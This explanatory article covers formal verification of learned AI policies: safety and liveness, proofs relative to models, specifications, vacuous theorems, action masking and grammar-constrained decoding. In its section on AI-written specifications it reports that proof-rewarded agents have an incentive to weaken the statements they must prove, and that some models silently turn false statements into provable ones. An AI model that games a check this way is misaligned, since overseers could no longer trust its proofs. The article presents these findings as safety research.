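# Formal guarantees on what learned AI policies can do, and how they compare with physical law

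## Learned policies and the kinds of guarantee

A policy is a function from what a system observes to what it does next. Thermostats and driverless cars both have policies, though a car's is far more complicated. A learned policy gets its parameters from training. Engineers choose the shape of a neural network and a score for it to improve, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters until the score is high, so nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a policy, or a machine that contains one, keeps to a precisely stated limit in every case the proof covers, including cases that nobody has tried. Engineers have proved such limits for decades for hand-written programs and for the control laws of robots and aircraft. Doing the same for a learned policy is newer and harder, and people disagree about how useful such a proof is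 once a real machine is running.

### A cart and a wall

For example, a delivery cart drives straight towards a wall. Its top speed is 2 m/s, its brakes slow it at 1 m/s², and a learned policy chooses a speed every 0.1 s. The rule is "never hit the wall".

The cart's state is everything about it that affects what happens next, which here is the gap to the wall and the current speed. An action is a speed the policy selects, between 0 and 2 m/s, where 0 means full braking. Each action leads to a new state, in which the policy selects again, and the resulting sequence of states is a trajectory. The policy receives only a sensor's reading of the state.

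### Why nobody can simply read the policy

If a programmer had written the cart's policy, a colleague might be able to check it in a minute. The colleague could find the line that makes the cart brake when the gap falls to 2.2 m and work out whether 2.2 m is enough. A small neural network for the same job might have two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output, and be defined by 1,185 numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some of these numbers (the weights) and adds up the results. Hidden units also apply a simple nonlinear function to the sum before passing it on. The distance at which the cart brakes depends on all these numbers together, and no single number specifies it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to training, in which people specify how a model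 learns but not what it learns.

Language models have recently become the most capable readers of raw weights, but they have more difficulty with networks produced by ordinary training than with networks written as programs. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra write, weight by weight, a network that plays the video game Breakout. Two language models then translated the network back into ordinary code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. But this network was effectively a program, and all but 815 of its 20,486 weights were zero. From the weights of an ordinarily trained network that played Whac-A-Mole, Astra recovered the positions of the nine holes but mistook the action that whacks a mole for one that the player avoids. Someone auditing the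 network would care much more about the action. Goworek and colleagues conclude that reading weights is "not yet a way to tell what a trained model will do".

Without tools, finding the relationships a network has learned quickly gets harder as the network grows. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, planted known relationships in networks that predict deaths among simulated patients, and asked Astra to find them. Without tools, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 1,217 weights, about the size of the cart's network, it missed a planted threshold in one of three runs, and a braking distance is a threshold of this kind. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the calculator hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions, so the calculator helped by letting Astra test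 the network on well-chosen inputs.

A model that reads a network's weights can also be right for the wrong reasons. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude did the arithmetic near the input and output correctly and recognised a well-known set of training images. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of one classifier, Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it misinterpreted every pair of classes it then tried to interpret, because it had relied on the usual order of the labels. These are mostly single runs on one model, but they are consistent with a change of priorities at Anthropic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team, which long aimed at a full account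 of how networks work, has shifted towards safety work that could be useful sooner.

A trained network is an exact mathematical function, so a proof can still establish what it outputs over a whole range of inputs, even if nobody understands why it produces those outputs.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists classify rules about trajectories by how they can be violated. A violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, and nothing afterward can undo it. "Never hit the wall" is a safety property, since careful driving after a collision doesn't change the fact that it happened. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the cart reaches the loading bay". However long the cart has taken, it may still arrive. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) expresses the difference in terms of finite trajectories: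 if a safety property fails, some finite part of the trajectory is enough to show it, whereas any finite trajectory can be continued in a way that satisfies a given liveness property. "Reach the bay within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because if the cart hasn't arrived by the deadline, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement.

Every property of trajectories is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved this classic theorem, and Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) gave a different, computer-checked proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. Both kinds of property matter in practice because a cart can stay safe by never moving. For the same reason, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that their robot controllers avoid collisions and,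 separately, that the robots can reach their waypoints.

Writers on AI often use "safety" much more loosely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), an influential programme for proofs about AI systems, explicitly uses the word to mean the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, whatever their logical type.

### Four kinds of assurance

Someone may believe that the cart will never hit the wall on very different grounds.

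The weakest guarantee is that the cart has not crashed in tests. Suppose it has made 1,000 runs without a collision, all starting from the far end of a long corridor, so it always approached the wall at top speed. The network might still choose full speed when the gap is 2.1 m and the cart is moving at 1.7 m/s, because no run tested that state. The cart would then crash the first time a pedestrian slowed it at the wrong place. Mitsch and colleagues repeat the old software engineering lesson that tests can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day.

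A statistical bound supports a stronger conclusion from the same runs by adding an assumption. If the 1,000 runs are independent and are a random sample of the trips the cart will make in service, a policy that crashes on one trip in 333 would have only about a 5% chance of completing them all without a crash. We can then say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 0.3%. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, from which they infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. "Probably" expresses only modest confidence here, because a car that fails at random, on average once in a million miles, has a 37% chance of a clean record. They also point out that the inference can fail if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, because the test miles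 would no longer represent the conditions the car faces.

A proof relative to a model covers every state that the model allows. The one for the cart is short enough to give in full. Suppose that the policy chooses 0 whenever the gap is 2.2 m or less, and any speed it likes otherwise. To be on the safe side, suppose also that the cart takes up a higher speed at once. Write v for the current speed. The cart needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is 2 m from top speed. The claim is that the gap always exceeds v²/2:

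- At the start the cart stands still somewhere short of the wall, so the claim holds.
- If the gap is more than 2.2 m, the cart covers at most 0.2 m before the next decision. More than 2 m remain, and that is enough to stop from any speed the cart can have.
- If the gap is 2.2 m or less, the cart brakes. Braking shrinks the gap and the stopping distance at the same rate, so the gap stays the larger of the two.

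The claim therefore holds after any number of decisions, and the gap never reaches zero. Mitsch and colleagues base their proof for robots on the same comparison of gap and stopping distance. In their proof, a robot with braking power b, maximum acceleration A and at most ε seconds between decisions may speed up only if the gap exceeds v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv). A cart already at top speed cannot accelerate, so A is 0 and the formula gives 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 m.

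The argument requires only that the network choose 0 at every gap up to 2.2 m. A verifier is a program that tries to prove claims like this one. It is sound if every property it declares true is true, so if it reports that the cart's network brakes at all those gaps, the network does. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles, so if the network does brake at all those gaps, the verifier will eventually prove it rather than return "unknown". Incompleteness is inconvenient, but unsoundness is dangerous because the verifier could approve a network that fails to brake.

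*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies this division of labour to learned controllers, including a cruise control that must not hit the car in front. It starts from a proof that a whole family of acceleration choices is safe, then uses a verifier to check that the network's choices fall within that family. The verifier is sound and complete for the networks and properties it handles. The resulting guarantee has no time limit, which a cruise control needs because it should be safe on a trip of any length. Many earlier methods could guarantee safety for only some seconds of driving.

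Physical impossibility is another kind of basis for a guarantee. If the cart's battery is removed and the cart is at rest on a level floor, with no other stored energy and nothing pushing it, it cannot start moving, because energy is conserved. No training run or output of the policy can change that, but the cart also can't deliver anything. A steel post bolted to the floor in front of the wall would be more practical, but it depends on its bolts as well as on the laws of nature.

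### The "if" in every proof

Mitsch and colleagues write their result for stationary obstacles as φ → [dw]ψ. Here φ lists the starting conditions, including that the robot is standing still, and dw is the model, in which a control decision followed by motion repeats any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and ψ states that the distance to the obstacle is greater than zero. The result is therefore conditional on both the starting conditions and the model. Every proof about a machine likewise shows that a property holds if the model and the assumptions hold.

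The proof for the cart assumes, among other things, brakes that deliver 1 m/s², a decision at least every 0.1 s and a correct reading of the gap. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², stopping from top speed takes 2.5 m, and a cart that starts to brake between 2.0 and 2.2 m from the wall hits it at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because the braking is weaker than it assumes.

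A proof that assumes less covers more situations. If the policy brakes at 2.7 m, the same argument works for any braking power of at least 0.8 m/s², and Mitsch and colleagues likewise extend their proofs to bounded errors in sensors and motors. The cart must then brake earlier, and some assumptions always remain. For instance, without a limit on the time between decisions, no braking distance is safe, because the controller might never run. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice but that the proof does not itself establish. For the cart, this includes the brakes, the distance sensor, the chip that runs the network and the verifier's own code.

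Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how doubt about the model affects the conclusion. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The cart makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, so if ε is one in a million, the probability of a shift without a collision is at least about 75%. The true figure may be much higher, since most departures from a model do no harm, but it can't be derived from the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, although an explicit assumption can still be false. A model's assumptions can also be easier to check. An engineer can measure the cart's brakes every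 morning, but it is much harder to check the assumption behind a statistical bound, that tomorrow's trips will resemble the test runs.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that runs only software with a proof of compliance, and describes the hardware's guarantees as "analogous to immutable laws of physics" for the software. A proven limit on a learned policy may be less dependable than a physical law, because it relies on sensors, chips and brakes working as well as on logic.

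## Writing down the behaviour to be guaranteed

A specification is a precise statement, in logic or mathematics, of which behaviours are acceptable. A verifier cannot work from the words "never hit the wall", so the specification must state which quantity has to stay within which limits, and at what times. The cart's specification takes one line. Many of the things people most want from AI systems are much harder to write down, and a specification can look right while permitting behaviour its author meant to forbid.

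### The cart's rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time. In its most common form, linear temporal logic, a formula is true or false of a whole trajectory. The cart's rule is

□(d > 0)

Here d is the gap to the wall in metres, and the part in brackets is a claim about a single state. The box means "always", so the formula is true of a trajectory if d is greater than zero in the first state and in every later one. A diamond means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". If *bay* is true whenever the cart stands at the loading bay, then

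□(d > 0) ∧ ◇bay

requires the cart to stay off the wall and also to arrive. The order of the symbols matters when they combine. □◇bay means that at every moment a visit to the bay still lies ahead, so the cart has to keep coming back. ◇□bay means that from some moment on the cart stays at the bay for good. An engineer who swaps the two has specified a different machine.

The braking rule that the cart's proof relied on looks like this:

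□(r ≤ 2.2 → u = 0)

The sensor's reading is r, the speed that the policy chooses is u, and the arrow means "if … then".

Even the meaning of □(d > 0) depends on what counts as a state. If the states are snapshots taken every 0.1 s, a cart that touches the wall and bounces back between two snapshots still satisfies the formula. The robot proofs by Mitsch and colleagues rule this out, because a run of their model can end at any instant and the distance must be positive whenever it ends.

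Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft specify large software systems in TLA+, a language that includes linear temporal logic. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists properties of a spinlock, which is code that lets only one thread of a program use shared data at a time. One is a safety property, that at most one thread holds the lock at any moment. Another is a liveness property, that every thread eventually releases a lock it has acquired, or □(holds → ◇¬holds) for each thread, where ¬ means "not". A TLA+ file also describes the system, through its variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them. Engineers often call this description a specification too, but it is a model, and it can misdescribe the system even if every property is right.

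### A property of a real network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for the computers on board, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to another aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network returns a score for each possible piece of advice, which is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

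Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. One is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities:

- If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
- then min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) < clear of conflict.

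Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4° of dead ahead and is flying almost exactly the opposite way. The first line is a precondition, which selects the inputs the property applies to. The second is a postcondition, which limits the outputs for those inputs. The property doesn't cover an intruder 2,000 feet away. The precondition still covers infinitely many inputs, and a single exception would make the property false, so proving it takes specialised verifiers.

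### Outputs and outcomes

A verifier can prove the ACAS Xu property from the network alone, but the property doesn't imply that the aircraft miss each other. They approach at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even an immediate turn at 3° per second, the strongest that the system advises, would move an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the two aircraft are at the same height, they could collide even when the network satisfies the property.

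Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications that relate a system's inputs to its outputs from those that relate its inputs to outcomes in the world. People usually care about the outcomes, but proving anything about them requires a world model, a mathematical description of the environment.

The cart stops short of the wall on a dry floor but may hit it on a wet one, even though its network computes the same function on both. Any statement about the network's inputs and outputs is either true on both floors or false on both, so no analysis of the network alone can prove □(d > 0). The proof also needs facts about the brakes and the floor. Once the model includes them, the braking rule is enough to prove □(d > 0). Teuber and colleagues turn a requirement on outcomes into one on outputs in the same way in their cruise-control proofs.

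Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. If possible, the model should be an over-approximation, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. For the cart, the relevant effects end at the wall, but a more ambitious specification needs a much larger model.

### Harm, database servers and DNA

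Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that an AI system never do anything that may plausibly harm a human. They say that formalising this requirement would take formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, but neither is easy to define in general. If an AI-controlled hospital cart brings a medicine ten minutes late, the patient is worse off than with prompt delivery but may be better off than with no cart, so a definition of harm must fix what to compare with. If a nurse on foot would also have been late, the definition of causation must settle whether the cart is responsible. People have to make these choices before they can be written in logic, ideally through collective deliberation, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Where no single specification is adequate, they suggest using several, or a probability distribution over them, which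 helps only if some of the candidates are close to what people mean.

Other harms can be clearly defined, but we still can't prove that a program will avoid them. One objection to provably safe AI concerns a program that sends requests to other people's computers. Its author can prove that it never writes outside its own memory, or that it never drives two motors in opposite directions at once. It is harder to prove that the program never triggers a bug in someone else's database server, such as one that corrupts the data on an old version when it receives a certain sequence of ordinary requests. The specification, □¬corrupted, is easy to write, but the proof requires a world model that contains the server's code, including the bug, and the code of everything else the requests might reach. If nobody has discovered the bug, a model based on the server's manual will leave it out, and the proof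 will succeed even though the program could still corrupt the data.

Over-approximation doesn't solve this. If the model allows any server to do anything in response to any request, only a program that sends no requests satisfies the specification, and that program would be useless.

Advocates of provable safety answer that the proof should be about the server. Its owner has the code and can try to prove that no sequence of requests corrupts the data. Verifiers handle this kind of claim, which covers all inputs to one known program. This approach works for systems that someone can rebuild, but much less well for living things. A company that makes DNA to order might want a guarantee that no order leads to a disease, but nobody can redesign the human body to make that provable, or reliably predict what an arbitrary new sequence will do inside it.

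A narrower property is often enough. A DNA synthesiser could satisfy this one:

for every order s: printed(s) → no stretch of 50 letters in s occurs in a listed pathogen

The property only compares strings of letters, so proving that the machine's screening software enforces it is an ordinary verification problem. The biological knowledge is in the list, which experts can inspect and extend. The property does not cover a pathogen that is missing from the list, or an order that a customer has split among several suppliers, but it does prevent someone from simply ordering a listed virus from that machine. The reply is convincing wherever a harm has to pass through one device that somebody controls. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, which could do damage in so many ways that no list of narrow properties is likely to cover them all.

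### A valid proof of a false claim

A specification can also be wrong in a way that makes the proof easier. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found an example while testing AI systems that translate mathematical reasoning into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They started from a correct step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. They changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to Kimina, a model trained for such translations. A faithful translation would have been a false statement, which has no proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, print Kimina's version:

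theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51

The first bracket declares x to be a natural number, the second contains the hypothesis, and the conclusion follows the last colon. This theorem is true, for the following reasons:

- With a natural number as exponent, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. None of them is 5.
- The theorem claims that every natural number x with 3^x = 5 also satisfies 3^(x+2) = 51.
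- A counterexample would be a natural number that satisfies the hypothesis and violates the conclusion. Since no natural number satisfies the hypothesis, there is no counterexample.

Lean correctly accepts the proof, but it would also accept a proof that 3^(x+2) is 0, or that it is a million. The statement is vacuous, meaning that no x of the declared type satisfies its hypothesis. If x were a real number, the hypothesis would hold for x ≈ 1.465 and the conclusion would be false. In the correct version of the step, with 45, Kimina declared x to be real.

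Nobody can apply the vacuous theorem, because no natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, but it could mislead someone who sees only that the checker accepted it. A guarantee about a machine can be vacuous in the same way. In the form φ → [dw]ψ that Mitsch and colleagues use, the assumptions φ might include both that the brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² and, left over from an earlier draft, that they deliver at most 0.8. No cart satisfies both, so the theorem holds for every policy, including one that drives into the wall at full speed. The theorem also holds for every policy if an error leaves the model dw with no possible runs, or if the requirement ψ is true of every state.

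Contradictory assumptions can be hard to spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean version of entry 7.13.5 in the *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, which concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The Lean version had passed a check in which someone translates the formal statement back into English and compares the translation with the original entry. A later review of the proof found that two of the theorem's hypotheses contradicted each other. The case led to an automatic test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found a fault of this kind in CombiBench, a collection of problems for testing theorem provers, where an incorrect hypothesis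 about the smallest period of a word made an olympiad problem trivial. The maintainers have since corrected it.

A statement can also differ from what was intended without being vacuous. According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a suitable set has a maximum, meaning there is a point x whose value is at least as large as the value at every y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reverses the order, so that for every y there is a point x whose value is at least as large. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but it is trivially true because x can be y itself. The same mistake is possible with the cart. "Some braking distance is enough on every floor" means that one fixed distance is safe everywhere. "On every floor, some braking distance is enough" is weaker because the distance can vary by floor, so it is true even if 2.2 m is too short on a wet one.

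### How often AI-written specifications are faithful

Such mistakes matter more now that AI systems write specifications as well as proofs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes getting the model and the specification right. They also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. Several groups measured the problem in 2026.

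Cornish and colleagues made a false version of each of 12,784 correct reasoning steps and had eight systems translate both versions into formal statements. If a prover could prove the translation of the false version, the system had silently corrected the error. All four models trained specifically for translation did this often. Goedel, which handled correct steps best of the four, also had the highest rate of silent correction overall, probably because its training had rewarded provable statements. Four general-purpose models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less often. The test can't catch every unfaithful translation, because a system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

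Newer models translate correct statements far more faithfully. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used 227 statements from university mathematics. An agent built on the older GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real errors. Most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements came from seeing Lean's error messages, but the judges rejected nearly half of the statements in that gain. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which worked without tools. Other AI reviewers examined the 54 well-formed statements that GPT-5.2 rejected and found translation errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the accepted statements, so the true error rate is unknown. Both models may also have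 seen the source textbooks in training.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why checking becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a model's statements are unfaithful, 79% of the statements the judge rejects are unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, that figure falls to 8%, so a person reviewing the rejections will mostly find false alarms.

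Program specifications usually consist of a precondition and a postcondition, and each can be too strict or too lax. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list. A postcondition that requires only that the number be at the returned position is too lax. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it accepts the position of the last 20 instead of the first. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before is too strict, and a proof based on it would not cover this list. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote an adequate specification for 77.8% of 581 such tasks, as measured by hidden tests that included inputs people had devised to break faulty programs. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

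Completely vacuous specifications seem to be rare. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 specifications that mostly older models had written for existing programs, together with proofs that the programs satisfy them. Only about 1.5% had an impossible precondition or a postcondition that was always true. Just 42.3% passed all the checks for faithfulness, but many of the failures meant only that a verifier couldn't prove the specification equivalent to a reference. For roughly a quarter of the 7,081, there was firm evidence of a defect, such as a test case that the specification got wrong. A typical defective specification was for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The postcondition fixed the length of the result but did not require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9]. A review of 61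 suspicious reference specifications also found likely defects in 36 of them.

These studies mostly involve correct programs, whereas people verify a program because it may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a description of a task and a C program with a bug, without mentioning the bug. A faithful specification should make verification fail. Each model wrote a demonstrably faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. However, the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, and they could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications. The worst result is a specification that the buggy program satisfies. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 of them, under 4% of the total, and 27 described what the faulty code did instead of what the task required. The equivalent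 for a learned policy would be to derive the specification from the network's own behaviour, so that a proof would only confirm that behaviour, even if it was wrong.

Models of whole systems are harder still to write. *SysMoBench* tests whether an AI-written TLA+ model matches the real code of eleven systems, by recording what the code does and checking whether the model allows the same steps. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article from the operating-systems research society SIGOPS, reports a 2026 rerun with newer language models. Nearly all wrote valid TLA+, but they averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on the required safety and liveness properties. They tended to reproduce textbook designs. In ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's TLA+ model kept both votes, so an election could reach states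 that never occur in reality. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on writing TLA+ from plain-language descriptions and found even lower rates. At best, 26.6% of runs produced valid syntax and 8.6% passed an automatic check of behaviour.

Agents that can read a whole code base do much better. The team that reran *SysMoBench* has built one, Specula, which gets full marks for matching the code and for the required properties. *Specula* (2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, all of which the team reproduced in the actual code. A wrong model does less harm in finding bugs than in proving safety. If it predicts a bug that doesn't exist, the mistake shows up when someone tries to reproduce the bug in the real system. If a wrong model is used to prove safety, there is no specific event to reproduce, so the error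 may stay hidden until the system fails.

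## Listing or restricting the possible outputs

The simplest guarantee about a learned policy comes from limiting it to outputs that someone has checked. If the policy has few possible inputs, engineers can run it on all of them and check the outputs. If it has too many inputs to test, they can still remove the forbidden outputs before it chooses. They can restrict a language model to text that follows a grammar in much the same way.

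### Checking every case

The cart's policy takes a gap and a speed as inputs. If the software rounds the gap to the nearest centimetre over a 10 m corridor and the speed to the nearest 0.01 m/s, there are 1,000 gaps and 200 speeds, so the network can receive only 200,000 different inputs. To prove the braking rule □(r ≤ 2.2 → u = 0), a program runs the network on the roughly 44,000 inputs with a gap of 2.20 m or less and confirms that the output is 0 each time.

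The proof depends on rounding each reading before it reaches the network. A reading of 2.104 m enters the network as 2.10, and every reading of 2.2 m or less rounds to a value that the program has checked. Without rounding, checks at 2.10 m and 2.11 m would not show what the network does at 2.104 m.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, applied this method to the aircraft system ACAS Xu. They rounded the five inputs to the grid of the original table, which has 860,672 combinations of 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft. The original training data were unavailable for regulatory reasons, so they trained two networks of their own. Running the smaller network on every combination took 0.384 seconds on one processor core, and running the larger one took 0.866 seconds. The same results can be used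 to check any number of properties that each concern a single output. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds on several cores to check one property of the larger network.

Enumeration can also test the exact program that will be used in flight, which avoids a source of error in many verifiers. Computers round results as they calculate, and these verifiers don't model the rounding exactly, so their conclusions may be false of the network that actually runs.

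Rounding the inputs to a grid makes the policy coarser. The angles in the grid are 9° apart, so the network treats an intruder 4° to the left as if it were dead ahead. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which advice based on the nearest grid point still worked well. The enumeration shows exactly what the rounded network does, but whether the rounding is fine enough for aircraft is an empirical question.

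The larger network also disagreed with the table's advice on about 1.5% of entries. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) remedies this by storing the table's own entries wherever agreement between network and table cannot be confirmed, so that the combination matches the table everywhere. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compress the tables without loss, using graphs of yes-or-no decisions instead of a network. If a policy has few enough inputs to enumerate, a table could often replace it, so enumeration tends to work best for policies that have the least need to be learned.

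### Where enumeration ends

Every additional input multiplies the number of cases. If the cart had four more sensors with 100 possible readings each, there would be 2 × 10¹³ cases. At the speed of Jia and Rinard's smaller network, about 2.2 million inputs a second, one core would need about 100 days to go through them all, or 28 years with a fifth added sensor.

There are far too many possible camera images and texts to check every one. A tiny image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels, can take 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, forms. Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens. A core working at the same speed since the Big Bang would have checked only about 10²⁴ cases.

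Symbolic proofs can cover infinitely many inputs by treating whole regions at once. But according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the work of finding exactly which inputs lead to unsafe actions can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Outputs are often much easier to list. A cart with a camera still only chooses a speed.

### Masking forbidden actions

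Suppose the cart chooses between 0, 1 and 2 m/s. The network gives each speed a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. An action mask marks which actions the current state permits. *Reinforcement Learning control strategies for Electric Vehicles and Renewable energy sources* (2024) explains that the software replaces the score of each forbidden action with minus infinity before it applies softmax. Forbidden actions then have probability zero, and the other probabilities increase proportionally so that they add up to one. If the network would give the three speeds probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% without the mask, and the mask forbids 2 m/s, the other two rise to 25% and 75%. At a gap of 2.1 m, the mask permits only 0 m/s, so the cart is certain to brake.

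The braking rule now holds for every possible network, including an untrained one. A proof has to cover the few lines of code that compute the mask and the code that applies it, and it remains valid after retraining. The guarantee requires that the mask always leave at least one action. The cart can always brake, but in other systems a state may have no safe action left. Some programs use a large negative number in place of minus infinity, and if every action is forbidden, they will pick one of them.

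The usual alternative is to penalise forbidden actions during training, which makes them less likely without ruling them out. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking also helps the policy learn. As the number of invalid actions grew, policies trained with penalties sometimes failed to find even their first reward, while masking continued to work. Policies trained with a mask still behaved usefully after the researchers removed it, but they were no longer guaranteed to avoid forbidden actions.

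Masking requires someone to know which actions to forbid in each state. The rules determine this for a chess program, and the stopping distance does for the cart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats masks as one form of shield, a broader class of run-time checks that may also require predicting where an action leads.

### Holding a language model to a grammar

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, and constrained decoding is a mask on them. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, use the example of a grammar for sums with brackets, such as 1+2 or (1+2)+3. Suppose that the model has written "1". The next step goes like this:

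1. The model assigns a probability to each token, say 50% to ")", 30% to "+" and 20% to stopping.
2. A checker determines which of these could still lead to a complete sum. "+" could, because the model might go on to write 1+2. Stopping is fine too, since 1 is already a sum. ")" is not, because there is no open bracket to close.
3. The software sets the probability of ")" to zero and divides the others by their total, 0.5, so "+" now has 60% and stopping has 40%.
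4. The software draws a token from these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the model stops.

In symbols, a permitted token with probability p gets the new probability p/Z, where Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens.

The checker needs to remember earlier characters. After "(1", for example, it must allow ")". For a date or a postcode, a finite automaton is enough. It has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them as each character arrives. Brackets can nest to any depth, so they require a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack. It adds a marker to the stack for every "(" and removes one for every ")".

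Enforcing a grammar quickly is difficult because tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols. For example, the token "tru" is only part of the symbol "true", while the token "}]" is two symbols. Testing tens of thousands of tokens from scratch would take seconds at every step, so practical systems do much of the computation in advance. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation, after some preparation for each grammar.

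Such shortcuts can introduce errors. Bhat and colleagues note that several optimised algorithms let ungrammatical text through or blocked grammatical text. They then proved in Lean that the checker of one fast algorithm, GreatGramma, allows exactly the tokens that can still lead to a grammatical output. While doing so, they found a bug in the published version that could let the model stop partway through a symbol. The theorem assumes, among other things, that whitespace can separate any two symbols without changing the meaning, which may fail for languages such as Python, where indentation matters. The proof also does not cover the machines that recognise the grammar, so an error in them would carry over to the output.

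### Constraining types as well as grammar

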